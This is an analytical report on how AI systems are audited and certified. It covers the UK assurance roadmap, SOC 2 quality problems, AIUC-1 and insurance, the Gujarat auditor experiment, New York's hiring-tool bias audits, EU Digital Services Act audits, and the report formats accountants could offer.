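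The UK government published its AI assurance roadmap in September 2025 because it wanted the country to lead that market. It counted more than 500 companies in the market but conceded that the quality of their services was unclear. It found existing credentials hard to judge, and noted that no organisation accredited by UKAS, the national accreditation service, issued any of them. It also cited a World Privacy Forum report suggesting that up to 38% of AI governance tools may use metrics that could cause harm, so a team with plenty of tools may still be measuring the wrong things.

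The government considered three remedies: qualifications for individuals, certificates for particular audit methods, and accreditation for firms. It chose to start with individuals. It sensibly decided against certifying methods because experts still disagree about how to audit AI, and a certified method could suggest that they agree. Certification is also slow. In one survey about a scheme for security products, approval took six months to a year on average, and many companies stayed out because of the cost.

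Access to information is another problem, because an auditor may need anything from a policy document to the inner workings of the model, depending on the task. Vendors worry about trade secrets. Some also don't know what an auditor needs, so they may hand over too much and create a security risk. One remedy is a secure environment where the auditor can test a model without taking a copy. The UK's AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined have tried this.

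Progress since then has been slow. In June 2026 the government announced a consortium under BCS, the British professional body for IT. BCS's *AI assurance leading a new profession responsibly* lists the consortium's first-year tasks, including a voluntary code of ethics, a way to register people who follow it, a skills framework and requirements on access to information. The founding members include UKAS, BSI and the National Physical Laboratory, but no accounting institute. This seems odd, because accountants have spent decades on the same problems of ethics and registration.

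A year after the roadmap, *One year on* (2026), by the trade association techUK, still described a sector with no agreed competency framework and no professional body. An £11 million fund for new assurance methods was due to take applications in spring 2026, but in September techUK was still discussing what the fund should prioritise "as it opens". The National Physical Laboratory had launched a Centre for AI Measurement, which may help with the lack of comparable metrics.

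Accreditation has moved faster. At the time of the roadmap, UKAS was still running a pilot for bodies that certify against ISO/IEC 42001. BSI now lists UKAS as one of its three accreditors for that standard, alongside the American and Dutch bodies. This is probably because UKAS could extend an existing system, whereas the consortium has to create a profession from almost nothing.

### Accountants or technical evaluators

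The best argument for using accountants is that they already have rules that a new profession would need years to write. They can't sign a report on a client whose shares they own. They must keep records that another accountant can inspect, and a state board can take away their licence. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) notes that most proposed laws on AI audits offered little guidance on independence, qualifications or quality control, all of which the rules for attestation already cover.

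An accountant can also qualify or disclaim the opinion if a vendor refuses to hand over its test records, and the buyer will see why. A technical consultant with no reporting standard could test whatever the vendor made available and publish a favourable result without mentioning what the vendor withheld.

Technical evaluators can reply that these rules don't help an auditor who tests the wrong thing. In the warehouse example, every control passed while the hiring tool turned away women with gaps in their employment. An accountant could document that audit properly, remain independent and still miss the failure. A good evaluator might have asked early on whether the test applications resembled those the warehouse chain receives. Chris Roe, a partner at Sensiba, similarly says that buyers ask questions that "policies alone cannot settle". Some people with an evaluator's skills work in research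 groups that review AI laboratories, and accounting firms would have to compete to hire them.

For an ordinary vendor, the best arrangement is probably for an accountant to sign the report and engineers to design and run the model tests. Accountants already use actuaries and property valuers this way. The accountant would have to evaluate the engineers' results, not just file them, so at least one senior person on the accounting side would need to understand the tests well enough to reject them.

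AIUC-1 reverses these roles, so the technical evaluator makes the final decision. According to Schellman (2026), AIUC does the technical evaluation and issues the certificate, while Schellman collects audit evidence, writes detailed reports and gives guidance on certification. This arrangement suits a product certificate, but the accountants' rules then cover only part of the result.

### "Fast and easy" SOC 2 reports

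The accountants' case depends on their following their own rules, and in February 2026 the AICPA's magazine, *Journal of Accountancy*, warned that some were not. *Promises of 'fast and easy' threaten SOC credibility* describes dozens of software companies that sell tools for SOC 2. The tools are useful to auditors, who can pull records straight from a client's systems instead of asking for screenshots, but some of the companies advertise compliance within weeks or even hours.

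These companies aren't accounting firms, so they can't sign SOC 2 reports. Some therefore refer their customers to a network of accounting firms, many of them small and some with overseas operations. Marketing for these referrals sometimes alludes to thousands of reports a year. If a firm with ten SOC 2 staff signs 2,000 reports a year and each person works 1,800 hours, it has nine hours for each report. An auditor could easily spend that long on just the 25 departing employees and the one late account closure.

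Terry O'Brien of Schellman said that any five reports from some providers would be identical except for the client's logo. The article that quotes him also warns that a rushed auditor may rely too much on inquiry. An accountant's independence is at risk if the accountant accepts an impossible deadline or if the software company has promised the client a good result. Journal of Accountancy's *SOC engagements* also warns about contract terms, such as those that limit the accountant's freedom to set the scope, obtain evidence or report deficiencies.

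Most of the critics in the February article work for firms that lose business to the cheap providers, so they have a commercial reason to complain. The software companies answer that they make SOC 2 more accessible and efficient. They are partly right, because a start-up with 12 employees and one product shouldn't need the same audit as a bank. But a report that is identical for every client can't reflect those differences.

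The AICPA alerted its peer reviewers to the problem in May. A template is hard to catch because a single copy can look fine. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* explains that reviewing one SOC 2 engagement is often not enough. A reviewer who finds warning signs, such as an unreasonable timeline, may compare about five engagements from different partners with one another and with the previous year's reports. Identical risk assessments, sample sizes and tests suggest that the auditors did not tailor their work to the client. AICPA's *Reviewer Alert* (2026) also has an article on engagement hours as a risk factor, so peer reviewers might now notice the nine-hour firm.

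Engagements count as "nonconforming" if the reviewer concludes that they materially violated the standards. The firm may then get a deficiency in its peer review report and have to revise its quality system or let outsiders review its finished work. From June, AICPA staff planned to contact the leaders of scheduled reviews early and help them choose engagements. The AICPA also has experts who recheck some of the reviewers' conclusions.

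These steps are sensible but slow. Under a three-year cycle, a careless firm could sign thousands of reports before its next review, and customers will already have relied on many of them. Comparing reports can reveal copying, but it may not show whether the tests were any good. A reviewer would notice if five AI vendors received identical bias tests, but would need the same technical knowledge as the auditor to recognize that a unique test was useless.

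Buyers can do some of this checking themselves. The February article advises companies choosing an auditor to ask about its size, capacity, sampling and peer review results, and a bank could ask its vendor the same questions about the vendor's auditor. The AICPA is also exploring a "SOC Quality Center", which could give participating firms a badge.

### The accusations against Delve

The best-known dispute about fast SOC 2 reports concerns Delve, a start-up that sells compliance software. In *Delve*, an anonymous accuser called DeepDelver claims to work for one of the company's clients and describes an email sent to a few hundred clients. The email alleged that Delve had exposed their audit reports through a publicly accessible spreadsheet and that the reports were fraudulent.

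According to IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), the main accusations are that audit conclusions existed before the observation periods ended, and that reports marked controls as effective when evidence was missing for access reviews, logging or incident response tests. If these are true, hundreds of companies could be relying on reports that didn't reflect real testing.

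Delve denies the accusations, saying that it doesn't issue reports, that independent auditors are responsible for the opinions, and that what the accuser called pre-filled evidence was a set of standard templates. Tech Daily's *Controversy Surrounds Compliance Startup Delve* reports that the company later described the criticism as a mix of fabrications, "cherry-picked screenshots" and data taken out of context. Delve also said that it had hired a cybersecurity firm, that the evidence pointed to a malicious attack rather than a genuine whistleblower, and that it was removing from its network any audit firms that fell short.

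The accusation is anonymous and Delve disputes it, so it is not enough to conclude that Delve did any of this. But Delve's reply confirms that it has a network of audit firms and can remove firms from it. An accounting firm that gets most of its clients through such a network has to please both the client and the software company, and neither wants a long list of deviations. The software company can use its power to remove careless auditors, but if it is dishonest, it can just as easily remove strict ones.

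A similar market for AI reports could be worse because hardly any buyer has read enough bias tests to recognise a superficial one. Security buyers have that experience with SOC 2 reports, and some of them reject superficial ones.

### One firm with several roles

AIUC writes the AIUC-1 standard, accredits the auditors, tests the agents, issues the certificates and offers insurance to the companies that pass. For ISO/IEC 42001, separate organisations write the standard, accredit the certification bodies and certify companies. The certification body is still paid by the company it audits, but it can't lower the standard or accredit itself.

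AIUC has a conflict of interest because it earns more if more companies get certified, and it could certify more by making the tests easier. Its chief executive, Rune Kvist, argues that insurance works against this because it "creates financial incentives to reduce the risk" (Goldman, 2025, *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?*). An insurer that certifies a dangerous agent has to pay when the agent causes damage. Agents that pass the audit could also get better terms, much as drivers pay less for a car with airbags.

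This argument is serious, and an ordinary audit firm can't make it. The firm gets its fee even if the client's system later fails, and the failure hurts the firm only if someone sues or its reputation suffers. But the argument depends on who pays the claims. The Star's *What if AI goes rogue?* (2025) reports that AIUC works with some of the largest insurance companies to provide the policies. According to Coverager's *ElevenLabs secures AI agent insurance*, the voice company ElevenLabs credited its AIUC-1 tests with enabling "leading insurers" to offer it a policy.

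Suppose a certifier could earn $50,000 by passing a doubtful agent, and the agent would probably cause $200,000 in insured losses. A certifier that bore all the losses would be $150,000 worse off and should refuse. If it bore 10% of them, it would pay $20,000 and come out $30,000 ahead. It would lose money by passing the agent only if it bore more than a quarter of the losses. A buyer who finds Kvist's argument persuasive should ask what share AIUC keeps. The partner insurers also have a strong interest in good tests, but this helps only if they check the tests and don't simply accept the certificate.

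Insurers also care about claims, which are not the same as harm. LawAI lists refusing payment in some cases among the tools insurers use to control risk, but this saves the insurer money without helping anyone who got hurt. If a hiring tool unfairly rejects 500 women and none of them finds out, the insurer pays nothing and has no financial reason to want a stricter bias test.

Some of the most useful evidence comes from *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025), which was written by an AIUC employee but not funded by AIUC. It collects cases in which insurers made an industry safer, for example by enforcing safety codes and paying for research, and others in which they underpriced risks to win customers or encouraged policyholders to tick boxes and hide information. Trout concludes that insurance has much more potential to reduce harm from catastrophes that hurt outsiders than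 from small risks or accidents that hurt a product's own customers, because liability and competition already push companies to prevent the latter. Trout thinks that using insurance against catastrophes would need a carefully designed legal mandate.

An agent that pays an invoice to the wrong account is an ordinary product failure. Most of Goldman's examples of what a policy might cover, such as a leak of customer data or misquoted tax information, also look like ordinary product failures. On Trout's analysis, then, the insurance argument is weakest for the everyday failures that most buyers of AI agents worry about.

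The separate audit firms reduce the conflict somewhat, since Schellman or BSI can report that a company lacks a control. But AIUC decides which firms may audit, and no outside firm has to repeat AIUC's technical tests. In the joint offering with the AICPA, an accountant whose opinion relied on those tests would have to assess AIUC's objectivity as a specialist, and AIUC's income from certificates and insurance would count against it. Having a second laboratory repeat some of the tests would help.

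The AICPA has mixed interests as well. It writes the SOC 2 criteria and the attestation standards, runs the peer reviews and represents the accountants who sell the reports. State boards provide an outside check because they control the accountants' licences, but no equivalent body oversees AIUC.

### The experiment in Gujarat

Audit firms and AIUC both earn their fees from the companies they assess. The best evidence on whether this affects audits comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions and report to the regulator. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran a two-year experiment with 473 factories there and published it in 2013 as *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

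About half the factories kept the old system, in which each factory chose and paid its auditor. For the other half, the researchers and the regulator changed four things:

- They assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
- They paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund.
- They sent independent technicians to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings.
- In the second year, they paid auditors more for accurate readings.

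The old system was badly corrupt. Auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates (fine particles in smoke), but the technicians' measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit.

Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report a reading as compliant when it wasn't. Auditors who worked under both systems were more truthful under the new one, so the difference wasn't simply due to better auditors. The factories also cut their pollution by a modest 0.21 standard deviations on average, mostly because of reductions by the worst polluters.

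The experiment is relevant to AI audits because it is strong evidence that skilled auditors will misreport a simple measurement when the company they audit hires them. These auditors knew how to use a smoke probe, so better training would not have fixed the problem. Encouragingly, changing who hires, pays and checks the auditors reduced the misreporting within two years.

The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because the treated factories got all of them. The size of the effect may also not carry over to SOC 2, because a large American accounting firm has more to lose from a scandal than a small pollution auditor in Gujarat, and it faces peer review and lawsuits. The experiment therefore doesn't show that half of all clean SOC 2 opinions are false.

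Factory smoke is also easier to check than an AI model, because a technician could put a probe into the same chimney and compare the reading with a legal limit. Someone could rerun a hiring tool's bias test in much the same way, but most uses of AI have no agreed limit. The audit was mandatory for factories in Gujarat, whereas an AI vendor assigned a strict auditor could buy a different kind of report.

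Even so, a registry or a group of large buyers could copy most of the design. It could collect a fixed fee from each vendor, draw the auditor by lot from a list of qualified firms and have a second team repeat a fifth of the model tests. The repeated tests seem the easiest part to introduce, since vendors could still choose their auditors. Random assignment would need more qualified firms than AI auditing has now, so the shortage of skills also makes independence harder to achieve.

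### When the worst companies want the certificate

Even an honest certifier can mislead buyers if its requirements are too easy to meet. Benjamin Edelman's *Adverse selection in online "trust" certifications* examines this problem in the privacy and safety seals that websites displayed in the 2000s. Edelman compared sites with a seal from TRUSTe, the best-known issuer, to sites without one. To decide which sites were untrustworthy, Edelman used data from SiteAdvisor, a service that tested whether sites sent spam or offered harmful downloads.

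About 5.4% of the certified sites were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of the others, so visitors should have trusted a site slightly less if it had the seal. Edelman attributes this to adverse selection. A dubious site gains much more from a seal than a well-known, honest shop that people already trust, and if the issuer barely checks, the dubious site can get one just as easily. A competing seal from the Better Business Bureau had somewhat stricter requirements, and the sites that carried it did not show the same pattern.

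The study doesn't show that certification made any site worse, and it concerned consumers who saw only a logo. A bank that reads a full SOC 2 report gets far more information. Selection is also weaker if all large customers demand a SOC 2 report, because good and bad vendors alike will get one, and having one will do little to distinguish them.

AI certificates are still voluntary and fairly new, so adverse selection is a bigger danger for them. A vendor whose agent often fails needs reassuring paperwork more than a vendor with a good reputation does. It could look for the easiest option, such as a report that covers only whether an AI policy exists. If its pass mark is high enough, AIUC-1 should resist this better than the old TRUSTe seal did, because a bad agent has to get through thousands of hostile prompts.

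Researchers could repeat Edelman's comparison for AI by running the same attacks against certified and uncertified agents and counting the failures. They would have to choose attacks that the certifier hadn't used, because certified vendors might have prepared for the ones it had. AIUC could help by releasing the failure rates from its quarterly tests, including the rates for agents that did not pass.

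## What compulsory audits of algorithms and platforms have shown

A vendor can decline a voluntary audit that it expects to fail, but two laws make audits compulsory for some companies. New York City requires a yearly bias audit of certain automated hiring tools, and the European Union requires a yearly audit of the largest online platforms. Both laws took effect before auditors had agreed on criteria. In New York few employers published an audit, and outsiders couldn't tell how many of the others were breaking the law. In the EU nearly all the platforms published audits, but their auditors interpreted the same vague duties differently.

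### The bias audit in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, covers employers that use software to help decide whom to hire or promote for jobs in the city. According to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), the employer must have an independent auditor test the tool every year and must publish a summary of the results. It must also tell candidates who live in the city that it uses the tool.

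The auditor's main task is to calculate impact ratios. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) defines an impact ratio as the rate at which a tool selects people from one group, divided by the rate for the group it selects most often. The auditor does this by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. Suppose a tool screens 1,000 applicants:

| Group | Applicants | Advanced | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
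|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 250 | 100 | 40% | 1.00 |
| White women | 250 | 90 | 36% | 0.90 |
| Black men | 250 | 90 | 36% | 0.90 |
| Black women | 250 | 75 | 30% | 0.75 |

The ratio for Black women is 30% divided by 40%, or 0.75, which is below the 0.80 of the four-fifths rule. An auditor who looked only at sex would have compared 33% of women with 38% of men and got 0.87, and the comparison by race gives the same figure. The law's use of combined race and sex groups is a strength because the separate comparisons, both above 0.80, would not have shown this disparity.

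Local Law 144 specifies much of what MEASURE 2.11 leaves open, including the metric, the groups and the frequency, but it doesn't set a pass mark. Under the law, an employer can publish a ratio of 0.75, or even 0.30, and keep using the tool, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

The department also left several technical choices to the auditor. It doesn't approve auditors, and it sets no standard for statistical significance or test data. An auditor may leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, so an audit of 1,000 applicants could exclude 19 Native Americans. An employer using a tool for the first time may rely on data from other employers, even if those employers hire for different kinds of jobs. The warehouse chain whose hiring tool marked down people with employment gaps could therefore have relied for its first year on an audit of office hiring.

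### The search for audits at 391 employers

*Null Compliance* (2024) describes an attempt to measure how many employers were complying. In October and November 2023, 155 students at Cornell University acted as job seekers and looked for audit reports and notices from 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. The researchers then checked the students' findings and asked employers to point out anything the search had missed.

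The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers with open jobs in New York City, 14 had posted an audit report and 12 a notice. The sample was largely employers that hire Cornell students, so it provides little evidence about restaurants or warehouses. The students also didn't apply for the jobs, so they would have missed any notice sent only to applicants.

The data can't show how many of the roughly 95% of employers without a published audit broke the law. An employer in this group may not use such a tool, may not know about the law, or may still be looking for an auditor. It may also have posted the report somewhere obscure, or had an audit done and decided to hide it. The researchers call this "null compliance", where outsiders can count the employers that comply but can't tell which of the others are breaking the law.

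Much of the uncertainty comes from the definition of a covered tool. The law applies only if the employer relies on the tool's score alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions. Suppose two employers use the same software. The first gives the score 50% of the weight, an interview 30% and a written test 20%, so the law applies. The second gives the score 40%, the interview 45% and the test 15%, so the law doesn't apply unless the score can overrule the rest. Applicants can't see these weights, and each employer decides for itself whether the law applies. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' email, 23 said the law didn't apply to them, and all 23 may have been right.

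The results that employers published look surprisingly good, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.80. But in a companion study, people in the audit industry told interviewers that many hiring tools, perhaps most, fall below that threshold. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Before the students began their search, one employer had taken down a report that showed ratios below 0.80 for two groups.

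Employers have a good reason to behave this way. A low ratio could help a rejected applicant sue or attract federal investigators, whereas the city's fine is at most $1,500 per violation per day. The researchers put the theoretical maximum fine at $547,500 a year and note that a discrimination case can cost far more. The researchers can't prove that employers hid bad results, but the published ratios are what one would expect if employers did. A pass mark might have helped here too, since an employer that met it would have had a reason to publish.

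### The state comptroller's review

In December 2025 the New York State comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published a review of how the city enforced the law. It covered July 2023 to June 2025, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The review called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the handling of complaints and the accuracy of the city's compliance checks, as DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports.

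The comptroller's staff looked at 32 companies and found 17 instances of potential non-compliance, while the city had found one, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). They also made test calls about hiring tools to 311, the city's complaint hotline, and 75% of those calls went wrong, according to Employsome.

The difference between 17 and one suggests that some of the silence the Cornell students met was real non-compliance that a more careful regulator could have found, although the comptroller's 17 cases were only "potential" violations. According to the comptroller's newsletter, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the city had particular trouble when employers neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted audits. The worst offenders were therefore the hardest to catch, and complaints don't solve this because applicants often don't know that software has screened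 them.

The city has promised to adopt most of the comptroller's 13 recommendations. Illinois regulates the outcome more directly. Since January 2026, its human rights law has prohibited discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), so an employer there can't comply just by publishing a bad ratio.

### Audits under the Digital Services Act

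The EU's Digital Services Act applies its strictest rules to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These services must assess and reduce risks such as the spread of illegal content and harm to children. Under Article 37, they must also hire an independent auditor at least once a year to check whether they comply with the Act. In August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a search engine subject to these rules (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). The first audited period starts four months after designation, and the audit report is due within a year after that, so ChatGPT's first report should be ready by about the end of 2027.

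These audits are the closest existing test of whether accountants can give a SOC 2-style opinion on algorithms. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024), which sets the audit rules, requires reasonable assurance, as SOC 2 does. X's audit report for August 2024 to June 2025 is laid out like a SOC 2 report, with a "service auditor's report", a statement by management, and a list of tests and results.

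The auditor reaches one of three conclusions on each duty:

- Positive: the platform complied.
- Positive with comments: the platform complied, but the auditor has remarks about its benchmarks or recommends improvements that don't change the conclusion.
- Negative: the platform did not comply.

An auditor who can't reach reasonable assurance on a duty must explain why. The auditor also gives an overall opinion, and a single negative conclusion makes it negative. A platform that failed one of its 80 duties would get the same overall opinion as a platform that failed all 80. A SOC 2 auditor would probably qualify the opinion in the first case and give an adverse one in the second. Readers of the EU reports need to look at the separate conclusions to see how much a platform failed. Article 37(4), which *Auditing Recommender Systems* (2023) reproduces, also requires the auditor to recommend measures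 and a timetable whenever the opinion isn't positive.

The auditor has a legal right to access the platform's data, staff, premises and test environments. The auditor must test the platform's internal controls, but is required to test the algorithms only if it has reasonable doubts or decides that a test is necessary. An auditor with few doubts can therefore run few tests of the algorithms.

### How auditors filled in vague duties

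Many of the duties are as open-ended as anything in the NIST framework. For example, platforms must take "appropriate and proportionate" measures to protect minors. The Commission addressed this by having auditors base their criteria on the benchmarks the platform itself uses.

A platform might aim to review reports of illegal content within 30 days and always do so. An auditor who thinks 30 days is too slow could note this and conclude "positive with comments". A stricter auditor could decide that such a slow target breaches the Act and conclude "negative". The regulation doesn't make clear which auditor is right. This is the same problem as the lax tolerance in MEASURE 2.6, but here it arises under a binding law.

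*Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) compares how auditors handled the same duties in four reports from the first round of audits, which covered August 2023 to June 2024. EY audited YouTube, Facebook and Instagram, and KPMG audited TikTok.

| Duty | YouTube (EY) | Facebook and Instagram (EY) | TikTok (KPMG) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let users change how the platform recommends content | Compared recommendations before and after changing the options | Checked that the options were available and easy to reach | Could not get enough evidence on all the changes to the system |
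| Protect minors, including from targeted advertising | Reported "reasonable accuracy" in telling minors from adults, with no figures | Accepted the age that users stated | Disclaimed a conclusion on the general duty |
| Don't use sensitive data to target advertising | Checked that advertisers could not select sensitive categories | Relied on the advertiser's contractual responsibility | Tested whether the system blocked forbidden keywords |

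The Act bans advertising based on profiling when a platform knows "with reasonable certainty" that the user is a minor. For Facebook and Instagram, EY interpreted this as referring to the user's stated age. A 13-year-old who claims to be 19 would count as an adult, and the auditor could still confirm that the control worked. EY's reading is defensible, because the Act doesn't require platforms to process extra personal data to establish a user's age. But a parent who saw a "positive" result would probably assume that the auditor had checked more than stated ages.

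None of the three tests on sensitive data would detect indirect targeting. An advertiser who can't select "diabetes" might reach much the same people by selecting an interest in sugar-free recipes. To detect that, the auditor would have to look at who saw the advertisement.

Solarova and colleagues also noticed that TikTok received unfavourable conclusions where KPMG was open about the limits of its evidence, while YouTube received favourable ones on claims without published statistics. If this pattern is general, auditors benefit from disclosing less. Four reports from two firms are too few to establish a general pattern, and the researchers saw only the public versions, so the missing statistics may be in confidential annexes.

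DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* also compared how auditors of eight platforms assessed the duty to let users declare commercial content, such as a paid post by an influencer. All eight passed, although their auditors interpreted the duty differently and checked it with different degrees of rigour.

Solarova and colleagues propose that auditors simulate users and record how the algorithm responds. An auditor could, for instance, create accounts registered as 19-year-olds, use them as a 13-year-old would, and see which advertisements they receive. Auditors would also rely less on the platform's own description of its system, which can be wrong. In one study they cite, TikTok gave "You commented on similar videos" as the reason for 34% of the videos it showed to accounts that had never commented on anything.

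### Where auditors declined to conclude

KPMG disclaimed a conclusion on TikTok's general duty to protect minors because the Commission was already investigating the company. FTI Consulting, which audited X in the first round, faced the same situation and gave negative findings on duties under investigation, according to Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*

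An accountant has a reasonable motive for staying silent while a regulator is deciding the same question, but the reader then gets no conclusion on the duties that worry the regulator most. KPMG (2026) found that Commission investigations still constrained auditors' conclusions in the second round.

X replaced FTI with BDO for that second round. Albert criticises X for changing its auditor instead of working on FTI's recommendations. A company can change auditors for other reasons, but the Act lets platforms choose their auditors, so a strict firm has grounds to worry about losing the work. DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) lists the auditors of eight social media platforms. FTI was the only one outside the four largest accounting firms, and EY audited five of the platforms.

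### Results over three rounds

The auditors were willing to report failures. In the first round, 18 of the 19 audited services received at least one negative conclusion, and only Wikipedia received none, according to Compact (2026). KPMG compared the first two rounds:

| Conclusion | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 72% | 79% |
| Positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Negative | 11% | 6% |

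KPMG, which sells these audits, describes this as steady improvement. The platforms may well have fixed problems that the first auditors found, but the figures would also improve if auditors became more lenient or gave no conclusion on the hardest duties. Each column adds to 100%, so the table apparently leaves out the duties on which auditors gave no conclusion.

Reports from the third round were still appearing in early December 2026. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) found that most companies now compare their protection of minors with guidelines that the Commission published in July 2025. The guidelines give auditors an outside benchmark for one of the vaguest duties. A negative conclusion doesn't by itself make a company change, as Pornhub's case shows. It again refused to verify the age of all its visitors, arguing that this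 would endanger adults' privacy and push people to less safe sites. FTI rejected the argument and rated Pornhub non-compliant on minors for the second year in a row.

Some of the many AI figures in the new reports are hard to interpret. For example, TikTok labelled 75.7 million videos as AI-generated in the year to March 2026. An auditor could verify that count without learning what share of AI-generated videos TikTok had missed.

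### Criteria, enforcement and access

New York and the EU had almost opposite problems. Two auditors with the same data would calculate the same impact ratio, so vague criteria can't explain why so few reports appeared in New York. A better explanation is that employers controlled whether the law applied to them and enforcement was weak. A threshold would not have forced anyone to publish, though it would have made the published results more useful.

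Platforms publish their audits because they take the EU's regulator seriously. The Commission has fined the online marketplace AliExpress €550 million under the Act, for example. But stronger enforcement can't make auditors agree on what "reasonable certainty" means. The guidelines on minors are a more promising remedy, because the Commission only had to write down what it expected.

Limited access caused some problems in both places. New York employers mostly rent their hiring tools, and *Null Compliance* notes that neither they nor their auditors can usually see the vendor's model or training data. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the city's rules also leave auditors to work out how to get access and what evidence to collect. An auditor can calculate an impact ratio without seeing the model, but would struggle to explain a ratio of 0.75 or suggest a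 fix.

EU law gives auditors far better access, but KPMG still couldn't get enough evidence about the changes to TikTok's recommendations. TikTok may not have kept suitable records, or there may have been too many changes to examine. Legal access doesn't help if the records don't exist, so an AI vendor that wants an audit needs to start logging its model changes before the audited period begins.

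### How a voluntary NIST attestation would differ

A NIST attestation would probably have the same difficulties with criteria as the EU audits, because the same accounting firms would do much of the work, to the same level of assurance, and would again start from benchmarks the company chose.

New York's problem with scope would matter less. A bank buying contract software can ask the vendor for a report without knowing whether a law applies, and go elsewhere if it doesn't get one. Few job applicants in New York are in a position to turn down an employer over a missing audit.

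A vendor that volunteers may also cooperate more. Kim and colleagues distinguish voluntary assurance, which aims at improvement, from audits triggered by law that companies experience as punitive. They also describe the NIST framework as a tool mainly for internal use, so using it as the basis for an outside opinion would be new.

Voluntary texts can gain force over time. Twelve platforms have signed an EU code of conduct on illegal hate speech, and seven of them are large enough to fall under the Act's strictest rules. An auditor checks those seven platforms' compliance with the code every year, and the European Commission treats the code as a benchmark for their legal duty to reduce risks. The NIST framework could gain force in a similar way if a regulator or a group of large buyers adopted it.

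The comparison with compulsory audits is weakest for bad results. Eighteen services received negative conclusions in the first EU round partly because they had no legal way to avoid the audit. A vendor that expected a bad NIST report could cancel the engagement before the auditor signed it, and its customers might never find out. A near-absence of bad NIST reports in circulation would therefore be weak evidence that vendors manage AI risk well. A bank could partly protect itself by asking the vendor whether it had ever ended such an engagement early or changed auditors, and why.

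## What the report would say and who could rely on it

An accountant could already give an opinion on a company's controls over AI risk, or run a set of tests and list the results without an opinion. A bank would probably learn most from both. It shouldn't expect an opinion that a vendor "complies with NIST", because the framework is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. Texas gives some companies that follow NIST guidance a legal defence, and Colorado repealed a similar one before it took effect. An accountant's report could support such a defence but couldn't establish it alone.

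### An examination with an opinion

Suppose the vendor of contract software has written controls for 60 of the NIST subcategories and explained why the other 12 are irrelevant to it. It tolerates a miss rate of 20% for indemnity clauses, and its tool misses 15%. A clean opinion might read as follows (all the model sentences here are invented):

> In our opinion, the vendor's controls over its contract-review tool were, in all material respects, suitably designed and operated effectively from 1 January to 31 December 2026 to provide reasonable assurance that the vendor met the criteria in Appendix A. These criteria draw on version 1.0 of the NIST AI Risk Management Framework and include the vendor's own requirement that the tool miss no more than 20% of indemnity clauses.

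The bank can infer from the report that the vendor had a process for managing AI risk and that the process mostly worked during 2026. The report doesn't show that 20% is a sensible limit, that the tool suits the bank's own contracts, or that the controls still worked in February 2027. NIST has not approved the tool, the controls, or the report.

Without the opinion's last few words, a reader would have no idea that this vendor tolerates one missed clause in five.

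### A review with limited assurance

Accountants can't review internal control, so a review couldn't be a cheaper version of the opinion above. It might cover a measured result instead:

> Based on our review, we are not aware of any material modifications that the vendor should make to its statement that the tool missed 15% of the indemnity clauses in its test set, in order for the statement to be in accordance with the test method in Appendix B.

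The bank can conclude from this that an accountant looked at the figure and noticed nothing seriously wrong. The accountant may have done no more than ask how staff ran the test and compare the figure with last quarter's. Those checks could easily miss that an analyst threw away two bad runs, so the bank can't infer that anyone reproduced the 15%.

A review makes sense where full testing is expensive. Rerunning a tool on 1,000 clauses is usually cheap, so for this kind of claim the bank would do better to ask for that instead.

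### Agreed-upon procedures

In an agreed-upon procedures engagement, as the Journal of Accountancy defines it, the accountant carries out specific steps and reports the facts, without an opinion or conclusion. The steps have to produce findings that someone else could verify. For the same vendor, the report might include:

> We ran version 7 of the tool on the 1,000 indemnity clauses in Appendix C. It missed 150. We compared the vendor's list of ten releases with its test records and found no test before the release of version 4. We express no opinion or conclusion.

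The bank may rely on those facts, but it may not infer from them that version 8 performs as well or that the accountant thinks these were the right tests.

This form avoids the biggest problem with the NIST framework, since the accountant doesn't need a pass mark to count missed clauses. The bank sees the 15% and applies its own limit. Agreed-upon procedures therefore seem to be the accountant's best option at present for evidence about how a model behaves. The weakness is that a vendor that chooses the procedures can leave out the test it would fail.

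Accountants already sell agreed-upon procedures engagements for AI. *AI Accuracy*, a sales page from the accounting firm Sensiba, describes engagements under AT-C 215, the standard for this kind of work. The client chooses the procedures, which can include recalculating accuracy figures on a sample, inspecting records of how the client trained and validated the model, and examining how the client monitors drift.

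Sensiba correctly distinguishes these reports from opinions and certifications, but it also markets them as "independent assurance", which a buyer could easily take to mean an opinion. It lists "evaluating bias and fairness testing procedures" as one of the procedures. An accountant can report as a finding that a recalculated impact ratio was 83%, but not that the bias test was a good one, because that is a judgement.

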